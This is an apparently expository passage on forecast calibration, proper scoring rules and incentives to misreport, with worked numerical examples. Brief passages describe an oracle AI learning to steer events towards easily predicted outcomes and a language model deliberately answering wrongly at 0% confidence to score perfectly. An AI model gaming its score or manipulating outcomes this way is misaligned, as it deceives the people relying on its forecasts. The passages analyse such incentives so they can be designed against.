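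A forecaster who said 0.5 on all 100 days would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25. He does worse than the miscalibrated forecaster because her sorting lowers her score by 0.04 and her exaggeration raises it by only 0.01. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a more extreme example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. A third, who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one, is badly calibrated and scores 0.0625. Anyone who noticed her pattern could make perfect forecasts by replacing her 75% with 100% and her 25% with 0%.

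Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the forecaster with the 100-day record had said 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, she would have scored 0.21. She could know those numbers only in hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that she could do almost as well in real time. She would replace each forecast she was about to give with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when she had intended to give the same one. In the long run, this removes the whole penalty for miscalibration, whatever the weather does. No similar method can supply discrimination, because relabelling a group of days does not separate the rainy days in it from the dry ones.

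In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) derive the same split for proper scores in general, not only the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, the 100-day record gives 0.028 − 0.082 + 0.693 = 0.639. They also show that if miscalibration shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper score, which excludes the logarithmic score.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what happens. A temperature forecast is sharp if it gives a narrow range, and a rain forecast is sharp if it is near 0 or 1. The principle requires calibration because anyone can make sharp forecasts. If the forecaster had rounded her 0.8 and 0.2 to 1 and 0, she would have been as sharp as possible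 and scored 0.30. Among calibrated forecasters answering the same yes-or-no questions, however, the sharper one knows more, because the spread of calibrated forecasts around the overall frequency equals their discrimination.

### Calibration without knowledge

To be calibrated by saying 50% every day, a forecaster must know that it rains half the time. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that she can be calibrated without knowing even that, using a method of choosing forecasts that works in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, the result was ready in 1991, but Foster and Vohra had trouble publishing it because journal editors kept saying it "cannot be true".

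The method has to involve chance. Suppose a forecaster instead follows a fixed rule that turns the weather so far into a forecast for tomorrow. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes, for any such rule, a sequence that defeats it, in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It always rains on the days when she says 40% and never on the days when she says 70%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Oakes (1985) used a similar construction, in which the frequency of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. Because her rule is fixed, the sequence that defeats it is fixed too, so the weather could follow it by coincidence, without responding to her forecasts.

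If she draws her forecast at random, no sequence can make her forecasts fail in this way. Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather, possibly at random. If the rainmaker had to reveal his strategy, she could calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded, and over enough days she would be calibrated. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to finite games in which both players may randomize. It guarantees that if she can achieve a result whenever she knows her opponent's strategy, one random strategy achieves it against all of his strategies. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to reduce the expected average gap between forecast and frequency to 10 percentage points, and a million days are enough to reduce it to one.

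His proof does not give the strategy, but simple ones exist. Suppose that it has rained on three more days than she forecast when she said 40%, and on one fewer when she said 50%. She now announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the two gaps. The squares of the gaps add up to 10. The expected total after tomorrow is 10.43 if it rains and 10.38 if it stays dry. If she had announced 40% with certainty, rain would have raised the total to 13.96. She can always find either a forecast with no gap or two neighbouring forecasts with opposite gaps, because it can never rain less often than a forecast of 0% or more often than one of 100%. If the permitted forecasts are close together, the total of the squares grows slowly enough that the gaps become very small relative to the number of days.

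Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster is repairing her past record, not predicting anything. They suggest that the good calibration of well-known forecasters is less mysterious given how easy calibration is to achieve, though they do not claim that such forecasters hedge deliberately. By June 2019, for example, FiveThirtyEight had given 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and the events had happened 9% of the time. A low Brier score is harder to achieve than good calibration. If the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, no method could get an expected score below 0.25.

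### Expected calibration error

Researchers often summarize calibration in one number, the expected calibration error or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |*f*ᵦ − *p*ᵦ|

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, *p*ᵦ is their average, and *f*ᵦ is the fraction of those forecasts for which the event happened. The 100-day record has two occupied bins with a gap of 0.1 in each, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. The man who always said 0.5 has an ECE of 0, so he ranks better by ECE even though he could not tell the days apart.

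That fault is inherent to calibration, but ECE adds others. One is that its value depends on how the forecasts are binned. If all 100 forecasts go into a single bin, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 0.5, so the ECE falls from 0.1 to 0. The forecasts were too high on wet-looking days and too low on dry-looking ones, and the two errors cancel.

Using more bins prevents some of this cancelling but leaves fewer forecasts in each, so luck can look like miscalibration. If a forecaster says 50% for each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected ECE is 0.04, although every forecast is right. If the forecaster instead gives correct forecasts for 100 slightly different coins, and these fall into ten bins of ten, the expected ECE is about 0.12. Luck may also explain part of the 0.1 in the 100-day record, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 0.8 and 0.2 on 50 days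 each would have an expected ECE of about 0.045. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a forecaster knows the exact probability of every event, and the probabilities all differ and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. If each distinct forecast has its own bin, each bin holds a single event with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3 however long the record is. Someone who said 0.5 every time would have an ECE close to zero.

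ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change. Suppose it rains on half the days and a forecaster always says 0.5. Her ECE is 0. If she instead says 0.501 on the days when it rains and 0.499 on the others, and there is a bin edge at 0.5, the wet days fall in one bin and the dry days in the other, so her ECE rises to 0.499. Her Brier score only falls from 0.25 to 0.249.

### Measuring calibration without bin edges

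Researchers have proposed so many alternative measures of calibration that *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls it a "Cambrian explosion". *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard for judging them. Its distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. The forecasts of 0.501 and 0.499 become calibrated if both are changed to 0.5, so their distance is at most 0.001. If a forecaster can tell only two kinds of day apart, as in the 100-day record, the nearest calibrated forecasts to 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.7 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.1. A small change in the forecasts cannot make the distance jump, because the distance changes by no more than the average change in the forecasts.

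Finding the nearest calibrated forecasts may mean searching a vast number of ways to regroup the days. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the exact distance to them is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast exact method, though fast approximations exist. Estimating the distance from a sample also takes more data as the number of distinguishable cases grows.

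A practical substitute is the smooth calibration error, one of three measures that Błasiok and colleagues found to track a version of the distance reliably. It gives each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1 instead of using bins, multiplies each day's error by the weight for that day's forecast, and averages the results. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce, provided that the weights for any two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts do. The weights for 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the errors on wet and dry days nearly cancel and the result is about 0.0005.

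*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers forecasts from the point of view of the people who use them. Suppose again that a ticket pays one dollar if it rains, and that a user buys one whenever the price is below the forecast. At 60 cents a ticket, a user of the 100-day forecasts buys on the 50 days with a forecast of 0.8, spends $30 and collects $35. A user of the constant forecast of 0.5 never buys and makes nothing. At 79 cents, the first user still buys 50 tickets, but spends $39.50 and loses $4.50, while the second again makes nothing. At the higher price, users therefore do worse by following the forecaster with the better Brier score.

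The U-calibration error measures the worst case of this kind. For each bounded proper score, it compares the forecaster's total with that of the best constant forecast chosen in hindsight, then takes the largest shortfall. Kleinberg and colleagues show that optimizing a single score, such as Brier's, cannot guarantee a small shortfall for every user. They also show that full calibration is more than this guarantee requires, and that a forecaster can reach it faster by aiming at U-calibration directly, with a shortfall that grows only as the square root of the number of days. The standard is modest, though, since a constant forecast of 0.5 meets it perfectly on the 100-day record.

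### Looking calibrated by misreporting

Under a strictly proper score, forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found that this fails badly for nearly all measures of calibration.

Their example has blocks of three days. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet, and the forecaster knows all this. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the first day will probably not be wet exactly 50 times, so her expected ECE is about 0.013. A schemer also says 0.5 on the first day. He says 0.5 again on the second day if the first was wet, or on the third if the first was dry, and correctly says 0 or 1 on the remaining day. Each block then has one wet day and one dry day with a forecast of 0.5, so his ECE is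 zero. His Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083, because in every block he says 0.5 on a day whose weather he already knows.

The incentive also exists in sequences less odd than this one. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any sequence of independent events with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of events. A forecaster who misreports strategically can limit that growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of events. U-calibration has the same weakness. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) describes a forecaster who deliberately gives a biased forecast in the first half of a sequence and repeats it in the second half until the errors have almost cancelled.

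A proper score can't replace a calibration measure because it never falls to zero for a calibrated forecaster of coin tosses. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore changed the smooth calibration error so that it averages over random selections of days. A forecaster who misreports to offset past errors can't tell which of them will count, so he no longer knows exactly what to compensate for. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible.

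Hartline and colleagues removed even that gap for the case where the forecaster submits all her forecasts before seeing any outcome. Their measure cuts the scale from 0 to 1 in two. On each side of the cut, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible cuts. In the 100-day record, a cut below 0.2 or above 0.8 leaves all the forecasts on one side, where their sum of 50 matches the 50 wet days. A cut between 0.2 and 0.8 leaves an error of 5 days on each side, which gives (25 + 25)/100² = 0.005. These cuts make up 60% of all possible cuts, so the measure comes to 0.003.

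The forecaster has no reason to lie here because chance adds the same amount to her expected error whatever she forecasts. For independent events, the expected square on each side is the squared difference between the summed forecasts and the summed true probabilities, plus the variance of the number of events. The two variances always have the same total, so she can only reduce the squared differences, which are zero if she is honest. A common version of binned error divides each square by the size of its bin. Each occupied bin then adds roughly the same amount of chance error, so she can lower her expected error by putting her forecasts into fewer bins. The new measure removes this advantage but does not reward discrimination, because on a fixed list of events, a forecaster who always gave the average of the true probabilities would have the same expected error as an honest one.

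Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful if it shrinks to zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, and rain is then certain for ten more. The first ten days will all be dry once in 1,024 times. An honest forecaster, who has said 0.5 on each of those days, now switches to 1 and is left with ten forecasts of 0.5 and no rain on any of them. If she kept saying 0.5, she would finish with 20 such forecasts and ten wet days, so her forecasts would match the frequency of rain exactly. A measure that ignores the order of the days and favours the record that looks calibrated therefore gives her a reason to lie in this case. The full proof also covers measures that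 take the order into account.

However, the temptation to misreport can be made extremely small. Gokul and colleagues take an existing measure such as the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for luck, and replace any negative result with zero. They then add a small multiple of the Brier score. Since honest forecasts get the best possible expected Brier score, this addition limits how far a dishonest forecaster can lower the expected penalty. As the number of forecasts grows, the ratio between the honest penalty and the lowest possible one approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

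### Errors that cancel between groups

All of these measures use only the forecasts and the outcomes. A language model could state 80% confidence in each of 200 answers, half about history and half about drug doses, and get 95 of the history answers and 65 of the dose answers right. It would be right 80% of the time overall, and so perfectly calibrated, but someone who relied on the 80% when asking about doses would get a wrong answer 35% of the time. The model's Brier score would be 0.16, which is worse than the 0.1375 it would get by stating 95% for history and 65% for doses, but only a separate count for each subject would show where the difference comes from.

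Dawid describes a forecaster who bases each forecast only on how often it has rained so far. After *r* wet days out of *n*, he forecasts rain with probability (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the frequency of rain settles at 30%, so do his forecasts, and he is calibrated. But wet days tend to come in runs. If it rains on 60% of the days that follow a wet day, his forecasts for those days are 30 percentage points too low, and examining those days separately reveals the error. Dawid lets the examiner choose almost any set of days, provided the examiner decides whether to include each day before knowing its weather. Otherwise the examiner could pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look miscalibrated.

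Dawid also proved that a forecaster whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, and who updates them consistently, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run on every such set of days. Suppose the temperature turns out higher than her median forecast on 80% of days over many years. By her own probabilities this was a very unlikely coincidence, and she cannot consistently conclude that her forecasts are too low. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster is that certain of her own calibration. Anyone who relies on forecasts therefore has to check calibration against the record, because the forecaster's own opinion of it is not evidence.

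Multicalibration is computer scientists' term for calibration across many overlapping groups. It is harder to achieve than overall calibration, but it doesn't prove knowledge of the subject either. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* extends the randomizing method to any list of checks that someone could number one by one, such as odd days, even days and days after rain. Nobody can be calibrated on every possible subset of days, since one subset consists of exactly the wet days. In practice, the amount of data limits how many groups a test can check. Splitting 1,000 forecasts into twenty groups with ten bins each would leave an average of five per bin, far too few to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one.

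### When to report which

A proper score on the same questions is the right way to decide which of two forecasters knows more, or to reward one of them. Foster and Hart conclude this in *Calibeating* because a forecaster without expertise can guarantee calibration but not a low Brier score.

Calibration matters most when one person makes the forecast and another acts on it. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in a strange city and hears the chance of rain. If she knows that the local forecasts are calibrated, she can apply her own rule, such as taking an umbrella when the chance is above 70%, without studying the city's past weather. They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so the ordering team had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When a neural network that was both calibrated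 and much more accurate replaced the old model, the retailer lost money until the team stopped ordering extra. The retailer could have foreseen this problem by comparing calibration plots of the two models, but not from an improved Brier score.

The plot is usually more useful than the ECE because it shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low, and at which values. It should include the number of forecasts behind each point. The most useful number to report alongside the Brier score is the score of a constant forecast at the overall frequency. For the 100-day record, the forecaster scored 0.22 and the constant forecast 0.25, which shows that the forecaster knew a little about the weather.

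## When does a proper score fail to reward honesty?

The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score assumes that the forecaster wants only the best expected score, that her report does not affect the event, that someone will eventually score every probability she states, and that forming her belief takes no effort. Each assumption fails in ordinary situations, and the forecaster may then do better by misreporting or by not looking at the evidence. The proof also takes the question as given, so it does not cover speakers who choose which claims to make.

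### Prizes for the best forecaster

Few organisations pay forecasters according to their scores. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, most run competitions and give a prize or title only to those at the top. A competitor wants the best chance of winning, and the report that gives it may differ from the one with the best expected score.

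In their example, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and another believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007), Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. They note that well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value. Some competitors openly take their rivals into account. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He explained afterwards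 that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. When her rivals' reports are fixed, a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, but there are only finitely many ways to assign the prize across the possible outcomes, so many different reports must give her the same chance of winning.

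Their repair is to draw the winner by lottery. Take 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better, and give each of *n* forecasters the following chance:

chance of winning = (1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says 0.8 and 49.4% if she says 0.95. She can't change her rival's score, so she can improve her chance only by improving her own expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting honestly. Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of probabilities using competitive scoring rules* (2004) introduced the idea of comparing each score with the others' average and applied it to payments.

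The drawback is that luck matters a great deal. The formula never gives anyone a chance above 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among a hundred would win at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery on each of many questions and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but this can take thousands of questions. If one of two forecasters has an average Brier score 0.02 better than the other's, she wins each lottery 51% of the time and needs about 6,800 questions for a 95% chance of the prize. The method also guarantees honesty only if the forecasters regard the questions as unrelated.

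Exaggeration may not hurt an organiser who only wants a good group forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a later model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

### Risk and outside stakes

A forecaster paid according to her score may care about risk as well as the average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who earns 100 × (1 − Brier score), say in dollars, and believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. An honest report earns her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. A report of 50% earns $75 either way, and she will prefer it if she dislikes risk enough. If she dislikes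 risk less, her best report is closer to 75%. For example, it is about 66% if doubling her money is worth the same to her whatever she starts with, and this payment is all she has.

De Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory, argued that small payments would solve the problem, because people value small sums almost in proportion to their size. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small payments are not enough if the forecaster's fortune depends on the event. Suppose the same analyst will have $200,000 if the project succeeds and $100,000 if it fails. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a failure, so she lowers her reported probability of success to earn more if the project fails, using the scoring rule as insurance. Even with tiny payments, her best report is about 60%.

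The 1988 paper *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* separates the effect of a forecaster's stake in the event from the effect of how she values money. If every dollar is worth the same to her, an outside stake does not distort her report. If a dollar's value to her depends on how much money she has, but she has no stake in the event, paying her in lottery tickets restores her incentive to report honestly.

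*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010) describes a general way to pay in lottery tickets. The organiser calculates the Brier score, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and pays a fixed prize if the score is below that number. The forecaster's chance of the prize is therefore 1 minus her Brier score. Since she either gets the prize or doesn't, she wants the highest chance of it whatever her attitude to risk, and an honest forecast gives her that. Liu and Saona cite a result by Lambert that, without such a lottery, a rule that works for people with widely different attitudes to risk can generally reveal only whether they think an event is more likely than not.

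Tickets do not help the analyst with a fortune at stake, because the prize is also worth more to her after a failure. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limit and add that Karni and Safra showed in 1995 that no scoring rule can recover the belief of someone with a stake in the outcome unless the organiser knows exactly how she values money.

Even people with no stake in the outcome may not respond to lottery tickets as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. If the probability is 0.8, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 changes these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Students who saw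 such figures misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those told only that accurate reports would maximise their chances.

When the stated probability was not 0.5, most of the extra false reports were shifted towards 0.5. One student explained that a report of 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Honesty raised the chance of the prize by only one percentage point over a report of 0.7, which was attractive because it was safer. A *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* found the same bias in the original data. Hossain and Okui's own experiment had found the tickets better at eliciting probabilities, but only in comparison with ordinary Brier payments.

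### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 1956 McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. According to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij's *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. But published forecasts often influence the events they predict. If a newspaper announces that a bank is likely to suffer a run, readers may withdraw their money.

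Suppose that publishing a forecast of *r* makes the probability of a run 0.3 + 0.5*r*. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.6, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1 instead, the probability of a run rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and her expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better, so she does better by announcing a certainty she does not believe.

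If *q* is the probability of the run, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)², as before. The honesty proof relied on the forecaster being unable to change *q*(1 − *q*). Here, raising her report from 0.6 to 1 lowers that term from 0.24 to 0.16 and adds only 0.04 for inaccuracy. The total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1*r*, so every increase in her report improves her expected score. The logarithmic score discourages complete certainty but still rewards exaggeration. Her best report under it is about 0.82, which makes the run about 71% likely.

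Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that no strictly proper rule guarantees honest reports when forecasts affect the events they predict. Under fairly mild assumptions about that effect, the report with the best expected score, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, almost never matches the probability it produces. They are concerned with "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of system that would make forecasts but not pursue goals of its own. An oracle trained on a proper score could still learn to steer events towards whatever was easiest to predict.

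The distortion is limited when the influence is. Let *s* be the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the report. If the probability responds smoothly, then for the Brier score on a yes-or-no question,

gap between best report and resulting probability ≤ *s* × |*r* − 0.5|

For the bank, *s* is 0.5 and the bound is 0.25, while the actual gap is 0.20. If *s* is below 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast, and the best report lies within *s*/(1 − *s*) × |*r* − 0.5| of it. The two are therefore close when the forecast has little influence and the best report is near 0.5. For example, if the probability of a run were 0.54 + 0.1*r*, the self-consistent forecast would still be 0.6, and the best report would be 0.6125.

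For yes-or-no questions with a known limit on the influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scoring rules that make the error as small as desired. However, the penalty for a misreport of a given size must then vary enormously along the probability scale. They describe paying a person millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With more than two outcomes, some error remains under any proper rule.

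Another approach changes how the forecaster learns. She reports the current probability of a run as if her report would not affect it, sees how the probability changes, and repeats with the new probability. If her first report were 1, the next ones would be 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an AI trained this way might be safer, because it would not choose forecasts for their consequences.

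That choice matters when several forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each would match the probability it brings about. In another of their bank examples, this is true of forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer the one that would probably save the bank.

Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast *r* and the probability *q* it produces, leaving out the uncertainty term that the forecaster can manipulate. No one observes that gap directly, but an unbiased estimate is enough. If the same forecast led to two independent outcomes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the product (*r* − *x*₁)(*r* − *x*₂) would have an expected value of (*r* − *q*)². For the bank, that value is 0 at a report of 0.6 and 0.04 at a report of 1. The estimate needs two comparable outcomes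 under the same forecast, but a single bank supplies only one.

Forecasters can also influence the event they are forecasting. An employee who gives a 90% chance that a project will be late gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it is late and 0.81 if it is on time, so the employee has a reason to delay it. A language model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which give forecasters a reason to take only actions that benefit the organiser.

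### Advice about actions

Sometimes forecasts affect events only through a decision. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials introduce social distancing if they are told that many Covid cases are likely, and distancing then prevents those cases. If they are told that many cases are unlikely, they do nothing and cases rise. Neither forecast can be right. A conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it can be right, but only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can test the other half.

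A company plans to launch whichever of two products an expert rates more likely to succeed, and to give her a Brier score (lower is better) for that product alone. She believes that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance. If she reports this honestly, the company launches A and her expected score is 0.24. If she instead says 5% for A and 10% for B, it launches B and her expected score is 0.09. She gets a better score because B's failure is easier to predict, but by her estimate the company's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. Because A is never launched, nobody learns that her forecast for it was false.

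Othman and Sandholm identified this incentive in 2010. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast can undermine honesty, whatever scoring rule the organiser uses.

Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision maker should choose partly at random. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) attributes to Chen and Kash a model in which the decision maker announces in advance how the forecasts will determine the probability of each action. The company could give the product with the better forecast a 95% chance of launch and the other a 5% chance, then divide the expert's Brier score by the probability of the launch that took place. This division gives a rare launch more weight, which exactly offsets its rarity, so the expert's expected penalty is the sum of the expected Brier scores for both products.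 That sum is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if the expert is honest and 0.6325 if the expert gives the false 5% for A.

For this to work, the company must sometimes launch the product it expects to fail. It can make the chance of that very small, but the smaller the chance, the more it must multiply the score when the launch happens. A 5% chance requires multiplying by 20, and a 0.1% chance by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities produce highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the organiser.

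The company could instead give the expert a share in its success. If she earns one point for a successful launch, minus her Brier score, she expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 from A and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 from B. She now wants the company to launch the better product and has a reason to state its probability of success accurately, though her forecast for B is still untested. Boeken and colleagues prove a general result of this kind when the proper score is small enough relative to the payment for success. The company must also know what it wants well enough to base a payment on it.

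Hudson (2024) proves in *Joint Scoring Rules* that zero-sum competition between several experts removes their incentive to steer the decision. An expert paid according to how much she outscores a rival on the same launch gains nothing from an easy question, since it is equally easy for both. The decision maker can then take the action she prefers. Hudson reports that training on this objective improved accuracy and decisions in a toy environment and could eliminate previously learned manipulation.

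### Paying for evidence

A forecaster can report her belief honestly without having done any research. Suppose she must forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and can pay to flip it today. If every bias is equally likely beforehand and she earns $100 × (1 − Brier score), the first flip adds an average of $2.78 to her earnings, the second $1.39 and the third $0.83. If each flip costs $1.20, she does best to stop after two.

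Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg studied this problem in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2021), which forms a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). They derive an index for each proper scoring rule that measures the forecaster's average error once she has chosen how many flips to pay for, and then find the rule with the best index. Paying more for every score would also encourage research, but a client with a limited budget has to change the shape of the rule.

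The scoring rule that best encourages research can be crude. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, and research would move her belief to either 70% or 30%. If she earns 1 minus the Brier score, she expects 0.75 without research and 0.79 with it, a gain of 0.04. If she instead earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the event happens and 0 otherwise, she expects 0.5 without research and 0.7 with it. That gain is 0.20, five times as large, though the maximum reward is 1 under both rules.

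Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Liu and Saona, found that a rule of this kind gives the strongest incentive to acquire a single piece of information when payments are capped and the client knows what the research could reveal. Expected payment, plotted against belief, forms a V with its lowest point at the belief the forecaster would hold without research. For an event with a prior chance of 10%, the rule could pay 1 for a correct bet that it will happen and 1/9 for a correct bet that it won't. A forecaster who has done no research then expects the same payment from either bet. Liu and Saona find a similar optimum for risk-averse forecasters, with payments adjusted to the degree of risk aversion.

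Other aims lead to other rules. In a model by Wu (2026), also described by Liu and Saona, the forecaster chooses how precisely to measure a quantity. The rule that gets her to measure most precisely pays the whole budget if her report is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise.

At a prior of 50%, the V-shaped rule just counts correct calls, so it is proper but not strictly proper. It gives the forecaster a strong reason to find out which side is more likely, but no reason to report how likely it is. A client who also wants the probability can, for example, combine nine parts of the V-shaped rule with one part of the Brier-based payment. This mix would still reward the research with 0.184, and would make the honest probability the single best report.

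## What is rewarded when the label is a rater's approval?

The proof that an honest report gets the best expected score depends only on the label, not on whether the claim is true. If raters supply the label, a speaker therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that the raters will accept the claim.

Suppose a speaker thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true but 90% likely to be accepted by raters. Scored against the raters' labels, a report of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.18, while a report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09, the lowest she can get. Scored against the facts, moving from 0.6 to 0.9 would worsen her expected score from 0.24 to 0.33. A calibration test that uses the raters' labels would not detect the problem. If she makes many such claims with 90% confidence, raters will accept 90% of them, and she will appear perfectly calibrated even though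 only 60% of the claims are true.

### When the error rates are known

Suppose raters mark a share *a* of true claims false and a share *b* of false claims true. A speaker who believes a claim with probability *p* then expects the label "true" with probability

(1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

With both error rates at 0.1, a speaker whose belief is 0.95 should report 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. A belief of 0.05 becomes a report of 0.14, and even a speaker who is certain should report 0.9 or 0.1 rather than 1 or 0. Lopsided errors push every report in one direction. The raters in the first example might accept every true claim and three-quarters of the false ones. A belief of 0.6 then becomes a report of 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9, and the speaker should report 0.75 for a claim she knows to be false.

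If the error rates are the same for every claim and add up to less than 1, the reports still rank the claims in the right order, and anyone who knows the rates can convert them back into beliefs. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, build the conversion into the score itself. Let *S*₁ be the score that a report would earn under some strictly proper rule if the claim were true, and *S*₀ the score if it were false. The surrogate scores are

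score if the label is "true" = ((1 − *b*)*S*₁ − *a* *S*₀)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

score if the label is "false" = ((1 − *a*)*S*₀ − *b* *S*₁)/(1 − *a* − *b*)

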